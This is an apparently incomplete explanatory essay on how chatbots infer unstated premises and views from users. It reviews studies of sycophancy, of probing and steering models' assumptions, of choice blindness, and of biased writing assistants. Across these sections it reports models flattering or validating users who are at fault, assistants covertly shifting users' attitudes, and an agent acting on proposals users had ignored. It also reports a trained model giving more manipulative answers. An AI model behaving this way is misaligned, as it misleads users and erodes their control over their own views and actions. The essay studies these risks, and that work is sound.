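*Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's estimate of a person's view changes when the person's own words stay the same. The study used 1,821 Reddit conversations about the AI systems DeepSeek, Claude and Llama. A model read each conversation without one user's final message and predicted whether that user was positive, neutral or negative about the system. Its predictions matched the reference labels 77.6% of the time, but those labels came from a model that had read the final message, not from the users.

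The researchers then rewrote the last message from somebody else in the conversation and had the model predict the user's view again. They scored a negative view as −1, a neutral one as 0 and a positive one as 1. With GPT-5.2 making the predictions, the average for the original conversations was 0.179. It changed as follows:

| Change to the other person's message | Change in the user's predicted view |
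|---|---|
| The same content in different words | −0.007 |
| A clearer explanation | +0.031 |
| Extra arguments in favour of the AI system | +0.080 |
| A meme in place of the message | +0.088 |

Zhang and colleagues also express the effect of the extra arguments as an increase of 44.8%. The percentage sounds large because the original average was close to zero. The average would change by 0.080 if eight of every 100 predictions moved one step in the positive direction and the others stayed the same.

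The change is not necessarily an error, because a good argument might persuade a real user, and a model predicting the user's response should account for that. The small effect of rewording also suggests that the model responded mainly to the message's content. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether real users would have changed their minds.

But the user had provided no new evidence, so the new prediction is not a better record of what they already believed. Suppose the main street user pastes in a neighbour's message arguing that cars have no place in any town centre, and asks the chatbot to summarise it. The message may be a good reason to expect that the user will soon have an opinion on this, but it is weak evidence that they agree with the neighbour, since they might want the summary to write a rebuttal.

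## How assumptions about a user change the answer

A chatbot can act on a guess about a user without mentioning it. Suppose the main street user adds, "What should I say at the council meeting?" A model that assumes the user is hostile to cars might suggest arguments for car-free cities, such as cleaner air and more room for pedestrians. A model that assumes the user is worried about safety might suggest a marked crossing, or a closure during school hours. The parent would probably find the advice about crossings more useful. A closure limited to school hours would be worse for the café owner, because it would leave no room for tables in the evening.

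Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested whether a user's apparent politics changes ChatGPT's answers. They gave it statements about guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination that are typical of either Republican or Democratic voters in the United States, without naming a party. They then asked, in new chats, eight questions that were not directly about those subjects. ChatGPT mentioned "economy" and "local" more often when answering the Republican-sounding user, and "democracy" and "global" more often when answering the Democratic-sounding user. The study is small, and ChatGPT's wording varies anyway, so the results illustrate the effect but cannot establish its size.

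*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models shift political explanations towards the views of real users. After 38 students had chatted with GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks, GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 explained government policies on ten topics, with and without access to a student's chats. The request did not mention the student's politics. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their views, and how accurately each model could describe those views when asked. GPT-4.1 Mini's description was at least somewhat accurate for 71% of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4's for 45%. Access to the chats moved the explanations towards a student's views by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, but only when the model could infer those views accurately.

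### Asking a model what it assumes

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or reassure users more than is justified. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) proposed that it often results from wrong assumptions about what the user wants. Someone who asks "Am I in the wrong?" may want an honest assessment, but a model that assumes they want comfort may tell them they did nothing wrong. The researchers use "assumption" as shorthand and do not claim that models have beliefs.

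One open-ended method prompts a model to describe its three most likely "mental models" of the user, give each a probability, and then reply. In one example, a user admitted to parking in spaces reserved for people such as expectant mothers and asked whether this was wrong. GPT-4o assigned a 50% probability to the user being annoyed by the reserved spaces, 30% to the user seeking justification, and 20% to the user rebelling against social rules.

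The researchers used this method on 500 prompts from each of six datasets. Three of the datasets consisted of personal advice questions and accounts of conflicts, including Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. For these three, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' descriptions, appearing in 12% to 16% of outputs. For the Reddit posts, it appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's outputs and 27% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. For a sample of general chatbot conversations, the word "validation" appeared in only 2% of outputs. The assumption is probably more common than the phrase, since the count misses paraphrases such as "wants reassurance".

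These counts do not show that the assumption was wrong. The user with the parking question asked, "am I correct in it not being a big deal", which does sound like a request for validation. In a separate check, crowdworkers chose the best of the guesses that a model ranked first, fifth and tenth for a message. They chose the top-ranked guess more than 40% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, but the difference was statistically significant only for GPT-4o and Gemini. Like the annotators who supplied missing premises, the crowdworkers were judging strangers, and nobody asked the people who wrote the messages what they wanted.

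In the structured method, the model scores nine assumptions about the user from 0 to 1 before it replies. Cheng and colleagues expected six of them to increase sycophancy: that the user wants validation, emotional support, companionship or a sense of belonging, that the user is right, and that the user knows more about the situation than the model. They expected the other three to reduce it: that the user wants information, practical help or objectivity.

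A judge model then rated the replies from 1 to 5 on how emotionally validating they were, how indirect they were, and how far they accepted the user's framing of the problem. Higher scores for emotional support went with more validating replies (a rank correlation of 0.62), and higher scores for the user being right went with more acceptance of the framing (0.47). But the model wrote down its assumptions just before replying, so it may have made its replies consistent with them. Asking for assumptions also made some replies more sycophantic, so the method can change the behaviour it is meant to explain.

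### Probes and steering

Cheng and colleagues also looked for the assumptions in the internal activity of two Llama models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. As a model reads a message, each of its layers represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers. A probe is a simple formula that predicts something from those numbers, in this case the score for one assumption. With h̄ for the average of the lists across the message, v for the weights that the probe learns and b for a constant, the formula is:

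predicted score = v · h̄ + b

The researchers trained 63 probes. On average, these explained 64% of the variation in scores for the larger Llama and 50% for the smaller one.

The scores often came from a different model than the one being probed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, probes on the larger Llama told high scores from low ones at 0.85 with its own scores, 0.82 with GPT-4o's and 0.81 with Gemini's. Probes on the smaller Llama did worst with its own scores (0.72) and best with the larger Llama's (0.81), which Cheng and colleagues attribute to the poor quality of the smaller model's scores. These results also suggest that the probes rely more on features of the message that any capable model would pick up, such as signs of distress, than on one model's particular view of the user.

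Steering means changing a model's internal activity while it writes. Here the researchers added a multiple of the probe's weights to the activity h:

steered activity = h + α × v

Steering with a positive α strengthens the assumption, and steering with a negative α weakens it. The user's message stays the same, so a consistent change in the replies must come from the steering.

Replies became steadily more validating with all 21 probes for three assumptions as the researchers strengthened them: that the user wanted emotional support, companionship or belonging. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information made replies less validating with all seven probes for that assumption. With six of the seven, it also made the models more likely to challenge the user's framing, though changes in framing were small overall.

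Steering other assumptions did not have the expected effects. Strengthening the assumption that the user was right produced a steady increase in validation with only two of seven probes. Models steered to assume that the user wanted objectivity became more indirect, perhaps because models avoid strong opinions in order to be objective. Steering had little effect on whether models accepted wrong answers to trivia questions or corrected patients' false beliefs about cancer.

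Most of the nine assumptions concern what the user wants from the conversation. None is a premise such as "Cars do not belong in cities," so the steering results apply to missing premises only by analogy.

### What people expect from an AI

Cheng and colleagues suggest that models learn their assumptions from conversations between people. *Verbalizing LLMs' Assumptions to Reduce Sycophancy*, an earlier version of the study, gives the example of "does my outfit look OK?" Someone who asks another person this may want reassurance, while someone who asks an AI may want an objective answer.

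To test this, the researchers showed crowdworkers 50 of the Reddit posts and 48 questions phrased to invite reassurance, such as "This headache is probably nothing, right?" In one condition, people said what kind of support the asker was seeking. In the other, they imagined asking an AI system the question and said what kind of support they would expect. The table shows how often they chose reassurance or emotional support over objective information.

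| Questions | No AI mentioned | Asking an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phrased to invite reassurance | 94% | 58% |
| Reddit posts | 68% | 54% |

The conditions did not differ significantly for questions phrased as requests for information, such as a request to critique an email for clarity.

The two conditions differed in the question as well as the listener. In one, participants judged what somebody else was seeking, and in the other, they said what they would expect to receive. A person can want comfort from an AI but expect facts. A follow-up with 90 messages used more closely matched wording, describing each text as either a "message" or a "user message to an AI". People again expected more information and practical help from AI, so the gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

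Even when they imagined asking an AI, people chose reassurance or emotional support more than half the time. By this measure, a model that assumed they wanted reassurance would be right more often than wrong, but it would misjudge a large minority. The researchers did not train models on different conversations and compare them, so the study does not show whether training on human conversation causes the mismatch.

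### Models that learned to distrust users

In *Social Priors*, published in October 2026, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson did change what models learned about users. They trained copies of the model Qwen3-32B on invented articles, reports and podcast transcripts about why people use AI assistants. Each copy's training texts described users with a different main motive. They then applied both of Cheng and colleagues' methods to 300 advice queries. The table shows the correlation between how strongly a copy assumed that the user wanted validation and how validating its reply was.

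| Main motive of users in the training documents | Correlation |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.31 |
| Helping others | 0.15 |
| Pursuing their own legitimate goals | 0.34 |
| Completing a task | 0.35 |
| Exploiting others | −0.02 |

The link held in four of the five models, but it was modest. With a correlation of 0.31, the assumption accounts for about a tenth of the variation in validation. In the copy given text about exploitative users, the link disappeared, and the assumption that the user was right predicted validation instead (correlation 0.35).

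This suspicious copy tended to assume that users wanted validation more than objectivity, yet it was the least sycophantic of the five on all three measures. One query shows how that could happen. A user asked whether it would be wrong not to help their husband negotiate a discount on a car repair. The original model described the user as feeling unappreciated and wanting balance in the relationship, while the suspicious copy described them as using the repair for "emotional leverage". Both descriptions fit a user who wants to hear that refusing is fine, but the original model's description gives much more reason to say so.

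Assuming bad intentions also changed answers less than one might expect. The suspicious copy attributed negative intent to 78% of harmless requests, while the other models did so for at most 2%. But it still scored 0.79 on these requests, on a scale from 0 (refusal) to 1 (direct help), compared with 0.87 for the original model. It was also more helpful than the original with malicious requests (0.27 compared with 0.03). The training had changed more than the copy's assumptions about users, since the copy also gave more manipulative answers on a personality test, so its lack of sycophancy could reflect general hostility.

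A model with this training might treat the mention of schoolchildren in the main street argument as a tactic, which would be partly right about the café owner but wrong about the parent.

### Does the stated assumption explain the reply?

Kumar and colleagues say the earlier steering results demonstrate a causal relationship between assumptions and sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues are more cautious, acknowledging that an unidentified factor may cause both, or that their probes may have learned features of language that merely accompany an assumption.

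The steering results show that the directions the probes found can influence replies, which a correlation could not show. It is less clear what those directions represent. Under the judge's instructions, phrases such as "I am sorry to hear this" counted as emotional validation, so a direction that only made the writing warmer would also raise the emotional validation score. Warmth is less likely to explain the changes in how often models challenged the user's framing, but those changes were small.

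Cheng and colleagues also trained probes directly on ratings of sycophancy. Steering with these probes changed sycophancy too, but in the worst case it lowered a general measure of response quality by more than half, compared with about a tenth for the assumption probes. They take this as evidence that assumptions are a step on the way to sycophancy. The smaller loss of quality is a good practical reason to steer assumptions instead, but it could have many other causes.

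Another test counts against treating a model's stated assumptions as reliable explanations of its replies. If a stated assumption came from the same internal activity that shaped the reply, the two should usually move together. When the researchers asked the steered models to state their assumptions again, the statements moved in the expected direction for 17 of 27 probes on the larger Llama and 15 of 36 on the smaller one.

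A model required to name three mental models of a user will name three, whether or not any of them affected its answer. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) suggests that such statements may often be generic. The researchers asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure. The predictions barely correlated with what the models did (0.04). Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well (0.28). These were predictions about behaviour, not assumptions about a particular user, but Sun and colleagues likewise found that models' audits of their own claims about users were a poor basis for comparing models.

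A model's stated assumption about a user is better treated as a hypothesis about what produced the reply. If a model says it assumes that a user asking about a main street dislikes cars, a researcher could tell it that the user drives to work every day and see whether the advice about car-free cities disappears. If the advice stays the same, the stated assumption probably didn't produce it.

### Sycophancy without a wrong picture

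Correcting a model's assumptions about its users would probably not remove all sycophancy. Some of the Reddit posters may really have wanted validation, but telling them they had done nothing wrong would still be sycophantic. In Jain and colleagues' study, models adapted their political explanations to students whose views they had inferred accurately. More accurate assumptions could therefore produce more sycophancy of this kind.

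The same study tested personal advice in situations where the user was at fault. Giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a saved profile of the user raised the share of its replies that did not suggest any fault by 45 percentage points. The share rose by 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and did not change significantly for GPT-5.1.

Whether a model agrees with a false factual claim may not depend on its assumptions about what the user wants. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic questions they could answer correctly, along with a claim that a wrong answer was right. The models often switched to the wrong answer when the claim came from the user, and did so more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert. When the user and such a source backed different wrong answers, models that changed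 their answer mostly chose the source's. Telling the models that only an independent grader would see the reply had little effect on how often they followed the user's claim.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that models treat what a user says as evidence and give it too much weight. This would explain why steering assumptions about reassurance had little effect on trivia questions. If the parent wrongly says that a car killed a child on the main street, a model might repeat the claim in a letter to the council because it assumes the parent knows what happened, without assuming anything about whether the parent wants agreement.

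Sycophantic replies that look alike may also have different causes. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) compared three proposed kinds of sycophancy across 948 situations. A classifier given only the text identified the kind 57.8% of the time, but the model's internal activity separated all three perfectly from its 14th layer onwards. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) also reports that the mechanism can depend on how a user expresses an opinion. In that study, disabling certain attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words, greatly reduced sycophancy with little effect on factual accuracy.

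Measuring accuracy alone may miss the drawbacks of such a change. When Shapira and colleagues removed a small set of weights that supported sycophancy, the models kept most of their other abilities but became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. A chatbot altered this way might be less likely to repeat the parent's false claim about an accident, but also less likely to accept the police report that disproves it.

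## What happens when people are told what they believe

A mistaken attribution does less harm if the user notices it and objects. No published study seems to have tested how often users do this when a chatbot supplies a premise they didn't state. The closest evidence comes from two kinds of experiment. In one, psychologists secretly changed people's survey answers and then asked them to explain the altered answers. In the other, people wrote with an AI assistant that favoured one side of a debate.

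### Explaining an answer they never gave

People often don't notice when they are given something other than what they chose. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces was more attractive, then sometimes presented the other face as their choice. Many accepted the switched face and explained why they had preferred it.

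In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) applied the method to moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. A slip of paper on the first page hid the opposite versions of some statements. When participants folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to the clipboard and exposed the opposite versions next to the original ratings. Someone who had agreed that large-scale e-mail monitoring by the state should be forbidden now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. The researchers then asked participants to read out and explain three answers, two of them reversed.

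Participants noticed fewer than half of the reversals, even counting those who mentioned a suspicion only afterwards, and 69% of participants missed at least one. Three raters who did not know the original answers judged that 53% of participants argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. Even when the original rating was at the end of the scale, participants missed 31% of the reversals. People who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing the reversals than others.

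Some participants might have noticed a change but been too polite to object. The researchers tried to rule this out by making corrections easy and asking increasingly direct questions at the end. They report that most people who had missed a change seemed surprised to learn of it. Politeness is therefore unlikely to explain most of the result.

*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar trick used during the 2010 Swedish election campaign. The researchers altered an average of 6.8 of each person's 12 answers on issues such as petrol tax, so that the total favoured the coalition the person opposed. 92% of participants endorsed the false total as their own. The researchers conclude that up to 48% were open to switching coalitions, but this figure includes people who were undecided from the start. Only 29% moved from a definite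 preference to the other side or to being undecided.

Later studies confirmed that people miss many changes to their answers, but not that these changes shift their votes. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) repeated the election study in Argentina, both on the street and online. Some people on the street said the questions had not touched on their real political beliefs, or that they could never vote for the other party. Online participants were less confident in altered answers they had not corrected than in unaltered ones, so they may have sensed that something was wrong.

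In *Depolarizing American voters* (Strandberg, Olson and colleagues, 2020), researchers in New York altered people's ratings of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump to make them more moderate. When the researchers told participants that most of their ratings were "open-minded", 94% justified this, about the same share as in a control group that justified its real ratings. But the participants whose ratings were altered did not become more moderate in their views of how competent each candidate was.

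| Survey | People shown altered answers | Altered answers they corrected | Effect on later answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral opinions, Sweden | 160 | 47% | Not measured |
| Election, Sweden | 113 | 22% | Voting intention moved 16 points out of 100, against 2 in a control group |
| Election, Argentina, on the street | 56 | 40% | Nobody changed their voting intention |
| Election, Argentina, online | 2,472 | 45% | 5% changed their voting intention, against 4% in a control group (not significant) |
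| Candidates, New York | 69 | 12% | No change in ratings of competence |

The rate in New York may have been low because the researchers made smaller changes, moving answers towards the middle of the scale instead of to the opposite side.

These rates could be too high for chatbots, because participants saw what looked like their own completed survey, which is much stronger evidence than a chatbot's statement that "you believe X". A chatbot user can also scroll up and check what they wrote. But the rates could also be too low, because participants had given their real answer only minutes earlier and could compare the false one with it. The parent in the main street example never wrote down the missing premise and may have no earlier view to compare it with.

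### How long the change lasts

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people still held the views falsely attributed to them later. In two experiments, with 140 and 232 people, participants rated political statements on a tablet, which then moved two of their ratings to the other side of the scale. Half of the participants only read out the ratings the researchers discussed with them, and the other half also explained them. Everyone rated the same statements again a few minutes later and about a week later.

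People accepted about half of the altered ratings. A week later, 41% of the accepted ratings in the first experiment and 47% in the second were on the opposite side from the person's original view, compared with 12% and 17% of unaltered ratings. This comparison may exaggerate the effect, because people tended to accept changes to views they were less sure of. A fairer comparison also includes the altered ratings that people corrected. By that measure, the false feedback moved attitudes by 13 points out of 100 within minutes and by 5 points after a week in the first experiment, and by 12 and 7 points in the second.

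Among people who accepted a false rating, those who explained it moved about 10 points further in the follow-up, which came minutes later. In both experiments, people who had to explain their ratings corrected more of the false ones (53% against 44%, and 56% against 46%), though these differences could be due to chance. Asking for reasons might therefore help people catch some false ratings but increase the effect of the ones they miss.

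A chatbot could have the same effect by accident. If it asks the parent, "Why do you want the street closed all day?", the parent may reply that they only meant school hours, or they may think of reasons for an all-day closure and end up wanting one.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

A writing assistant can put a view into a user's text without telling the user that they hold it. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant configured to argue for one side. The assistant affected the opinions in their posts, as judged by 500 other people, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), most participants did not notice that the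 assistant was biased.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, March 2026) reports two more experiments, with 2,582 people in total. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes them in detail. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group received autocomplete suggestions in favour of testing, another read a list of the same kind of arguments before writing, and a control group wrote without help. On a scale from 1 to 5, attitudes in the autocomplete group were nearly half a point closer to the assistant's side than those in the control group. The list had a weaker effect, so the new information in the suggestions cannot explain the whole shift.

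About 30% of the people who had autocomplete accepted none of its suggestions, but their attitudes shifted too. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that roughly three-quarters of people who used the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

The second experiment tested warnings. The researchers recorded the views of 1,097 people on the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and had them write about one of these topics weeks later. They told some people before the writing task, and others after it, that the assistant was biased. Attitudes moved towards the assistant's side in all groups, and neither warning reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci suggests that people may need a warning at the moment they see a biased suggestion, which the experiment did not test. The researchers also did not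 check whether the new attitudes lasted.

The reason attitudes changed is also unclear. People may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had written, or inferred their opinions from it. Or they may have found the assistant's arguments the easiest to remember when they took the survey.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examines how an AI assistant's ideas enter a writer's text. The researchers replayed writing sessions to 19 people who had just used an opinionated assistant, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Suggestions appeared after a pause of about two seconds, often before the writer had decided what to say next. Writers then judged whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of looking for an idea of their own, and if they agreed, they often developed it further. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

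In the logs, writers who saw suggestions on a topic were more likely to cover it, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. Some of this link may not be influence, since an assistant bases its suggestions on what the writer has already typed. But the link fits what people described in the interviews.

Suppose the parent types, "The city should close the main street because", pauses to think, and sees the suggested completion "cars have no place in a modern town centre". The parent might agree with this, although they would never have thought of it. Recognising a reason as acceptable is easier than producing one, and the parent could later believe they had thought of this one themselves.

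People can also misunderstand what an AI is telling them. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people rate statements before and after reading an AI's response. Detailed responses with a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Surprisingly often, people moved away from the AI's position, in many cases because they had misread what that position was. A user who doesn't correct a wrong attribution may therefore have misread it.

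### Goals that enter from the model

Models also add to users' goals. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) measured this in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, using 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. They treat a goal as an outcome plus a set of checkable requirements. For example, the outcome might be a one-day itinerary for Manhattan, and one requirement might be a rest stop after lunch.

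An AI judge splits each message into small actions, such as proposing an idea or carrying out a request. It then scores how far each action a influenced each requirement r. A speaker's contribution to shaping a requirement is the sum over their proposals:

contribution to r = Σ influence(a → r)

This gives a speaker credit for indirect influence, as when a model's draft prompts the user to ask for something new.

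Users did most of the shaping, and models accounted for 11% to 26% of it, depending on the type of task. Models had a larger share in the details. In chats, they contributed 33% of the individual requirements in academic writing, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis. The researchers also classified 30 requirements that models had introduced. In 47% of them, the model had worked out a specific requirement from a broad goal or an unstated preference, which is close to filling in a missing premise. Many of the conversations involved older models, such as GPT-4o, so current shares may differ.

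In a separate study, ten people looked at this kind of analysis of their own conversations. Their ratings of how much they and the AI had contributed changed by nearly two points on a five-point scale. Kim, Mindel and colleagues conclude that people misjudge their contributions. The participants found the analysis largely accurate, but choice blindness suggests another possible reason for the change. People may accept an official-looking account of their own behaviour even where it is wrong.

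Suppose the café owner asks a chatbot to plan a campaign for closing the main street. The owner specifies only the outcome, and the model adds that the campaign should recruit parents, cite accident records and ask for a closure during school hours. These requirements suit a road safety campaign, but if the owner approves the plan without much thought, they will be campaigning for a closure that leaves no room for tables in the evening.

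### When models write the arguments

If many people let models supply their reasons, public debate could become less varied. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares essays by people and models. Its main collection has 1,039 human essays from 195 *New York Times* debates. Five models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, wrote essays on the same questions.

The researchers call an argument unique if no other essay in the same group makes substantially the same argument. Larger groups give more chances of a match, so they calculate how often an argument would be unique in a random sample of a fixed size. For an argument that matches d others in a group of n, the chance of finding no match in a sample of m is:

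C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) ÷ C(n − 1, m − 1)

Here C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y items from x. For example, if two of nine writers make the same argument, each has a 50% chance of appearing unique in a sample of five.

By this measure, 65.3% of the human main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping basic hygiene but no longer pursuing total sterility. One human writer discussed religious purification rituals, and another argued that hygiene standards differ between cultures.

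The comparison probably overstates the difference. The newspaper invited its contributors, and editors organising a debate have good reason to choose people who will disagree. The researchers also reduced each model's essays to one representative argument, which removes any variety among them. When they asked the models for a varied set of essays, between 45% and 82% of the main arguments were unique, depending on the model. Even then, a typical model produced only about half of the distinct arguments that people had made.

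The models' supporting reasons were also less varied. Among essays with the same main argument, 9.1% of the models' reasons were unique, compared with 41.0% of the human writers'. In another test, the models received a human writer's main argument, tone and a short anonymous biography, and were asked to write an essay from that person's perspective. This only partly restored the variety. So a model might write about road safety even when told that the user owns a café and wants the street closed.

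These results concern essays that models wrote alone, but there is some evidence that the effect extends to people's own writing. A research summary listed with *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an early version of the 2026 autocomplete study, describes an experiment with 118 people in India and the United States in which AI suggestions led the Indian participants to adopt more Western writing styles. However, people can write in a similar style and still give different reasons.

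### Four risks for alignment

Alignment means making AI systems act in line with people's intentions and values. Attributing the wrong premise to a user can undermine this in several ways, and the evidence for each is different.

| Risk | In the main street example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a view nobody holds | The model argues against banning cars from the whole town. | Indirect |
| Shifting the user's view | The parent starts to want such a ban after the model attributes it to them. | Direct for biased writing assistants, absent for missing premises |
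| Acting for the user on a wrong value | The model asks the council for a closure during school hours on behalf of the café owner. | Indirect |
| Making different people's reasons alike | The parent, the café owner and a neighbour with asthma all send the council letters about accidents. | Direct for essays by models, indirect for public debate |

**Answering a view the user doesn't hold.** Sun and colleagues found that models often make claims about users that go beyond what the users said, and some of these claims must be false. But nobody seems to have counted how often chatbots argue against positions the user never took. Users can spot this problem more easily than the other three, because the mistaken view appears in the reply.

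The autocomplete experiments measured whether people moved for or against a policy. A premise that the model fills in usually supports a conclusion the user already accepts, so it could change their reasons without changing their position. A survey that measured only whether the parent supports the closure would miss this change. It could still matter later. If the council builds a safe crossing, a parent who has come to believe that the real problem is cars might still support the closure.

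An AI agent could act for a person on a value that the person rejects. The assistant that Chen and colleagues tested sometimes carried out proposals that users had ignored, and the model in Yun and colleagues' study often misjudged what people valued. Together these results make the risk plausible, but neither study measured how often this happens to real people. The user might see only the result of such an action, when it could be too late to object.

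Language models could make people's reasons more alike without attributing a false belief to anyone. If the café owner and the neighbour agree that the traffic is dangerous, a letter about accidents misrepresents neither of them. But the council would not learn about the lost trade or the fumes, and might choose a remedy that addresses neither. To find out whether this is happening, researchers would need to compare the arguments that councils and newspapers receive now with those they received before chatbots became common.

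### When a suggested premise helps

Some of the same researchers see people's flexibility as a good thing. In PsyPost's *Experimentally manipulated changes to political attitude can last over time* (2018), Thomas Strandberg says that choice blindness can "invite people to reason openly" in a polarised political climate. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg likewise point out that holding a fixed opinion on a complicated moral question is not always admirable.

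This has some merit, since participants often produced good arguments for views they had not previously defended. But the researchers had deceived them about where those views came from. Someone who defends a moderate position because they think they already hold it has not been persuaded by the case for moderation. The method would work just as well for moving people towards a worse position.

Better evidence comes from studies of chatbots that argue openly. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which a chatbot helped people reject conspiracy theories by answering their particular arguments. They also cite a study by Schmitt and colleagues in which AI support made crowdworkers' fact-checking nearly as accurate as journalists'. In both cases, researchers could use facts to judge whether beliefs had improved, but they have no such facts for judging whether a parent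 should put children's safety above drivers' convenience.

People can also learn about their own reasoning from a suggested premise. When Chittleborough interviewed student writers about assumptions that human readers had suggested, some recognised ones they had relied on without consciously thinking of them. Suggestions from a model could have the same effect. The writers could also reject assumptions they had not made, because Chittleborough asked them about each one.

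Models can be useful for finding new reasons too. When Kim, Chang and colleagues combined the varied essays from all five models, the essays covered 74% of the distinct main arguments people had made, including 68% of those made by only one person. Few individuals would think of so many. A parent who has considered only accidents might learn from such a list that exhaust fumes are another reason to close the street, without being told that they already believed it.

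## Asking, labelling and offering alternatives

A chatbot can suggest a premise without claiming that the user already believes it. Suppose the main street user sends the two sentences and asks, "Is this a good argument?" A model has at least five ways to handle the gap:

1. Attribute the premise to the user: "You think the traffic is putting the children at risk, so back that up with accident records."
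2. Present it as what the argument needs: "The argument needs the premise that the traffic puts the children at risk. Accident records would support it."
3. Offer alternatives: "If a car might hit the children, explain why a crossing guard wouldn't be enough. If the problem is exhaust fumes, a guard wouldn't help, so say how bad the air is."
4. Ask: "What would closing the street achieve?"
5. Leave the premise open: "You haven't yet said what closing the street would achieve. Add that, and explain why a smaller change wouldn't achieve it too."

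| Reply | What it attributes to the user | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute the premise | A belief about danger | Nothing extra if the guess is right. If it is wrong, the user has to notice and object. |
| Present it as a need | No belief, though the user may hear one | The advice about accident records is useless to someone thinking of fumes. |
| Offer alternatives | Only that one of them may apply | The reply is longer, and this one still leaves out the café owner. |
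| Ask | Only that the closure has a purpose | The user has to write again before getting any help. |
| Leave it open | Only that the closure has a purpose | The user has to find the premise without help. |

It is inaccurate to say that the argument needs a premise about danger, even if this sounds cautious, because a premise about fumes could also support the closure. A model could instead say that the argument needs some premise about what the closure would achieve, and that danger from traffic is one possibility.

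Questions can also contain attributions. "How worried are you about the children being hit?" presupposes that the café owner is worried about this. The owner might answer "very" because that is the easiest answer, which would then appear to confirm the model's mistaken assumption.

A model can combine these replies. If it leaves the premise open and then asks what the closure would achieve, the user gets some useful advice immediately and can ignore the question.

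### A rule for choosing

The best reply depends on how much the answer would change with the premise, how strongly the user's words support it, and how likely people who write those words are to disagree about it. A model could go through the following list and stop at the first case that fits:

1. The answer would be the same whichever premise the user holds. Leave the premise out.
2. The user asserted or presupposed the premise. Rely on it.
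3. The user did not state the premise, but hardly anyone who wrote those words would reject it. Rely on it without comment.
4. People could reject the premise, but the user's words clearly suggest it. Rely on it and label it: "I've assumed that you're worried about accidents."
5. People could reject the premise, and the user's words leave it open. Offer the likeliest alternatives if one reply can cover them. Otherwise, ask.

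If a wrong guess would be hard to undo, the model should also ask about a premise the user has only suggested. If the user wants a critique of the argument, the missing premise is part of the answer, so the model should discuss it even when it is obvious.

Asking saves the user time on average if:

(p − p′) × L > c

Here p is the chance that the model's best guess is wrong, and p′ is the chance that the model is still wrong after the user answers. L is the time a wrong guess wastes, and c is the time it takes to answer the question. In the invented group of 100 people, 70 are thinking of danger, 20 of fumes and 10 of trade, so a model that guesses danger is wrong for 30 of them and p is 0.3. If the people thinking of trade hide this when the model asks, p′ is 0.1. If a wrong guess wastes five minutes and a question takes half a minute to answer, asking is worthwhile because it saves one minute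 on average. If a wrong guess wastes only two minutes, asking saves 0.4 minutes, which is less than the half minute it takes, so the model should guess.

Asking about every gap would soon take too much time. Ten questions of half a minute each would take five minutes, as much time as is lost to the wrong guess in this example. A model should therefore ask only about the gaps where an answer would save the most time.

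The formula assumes that the user notices a wrong guess and loses only time. A user who doesn't notice may take the wrong argument to the council, or come to accept a premise they would once have rejected. For contested values, the model should therefore ask somewhat more often than the formula implies.

### A trivial fact and a contested value

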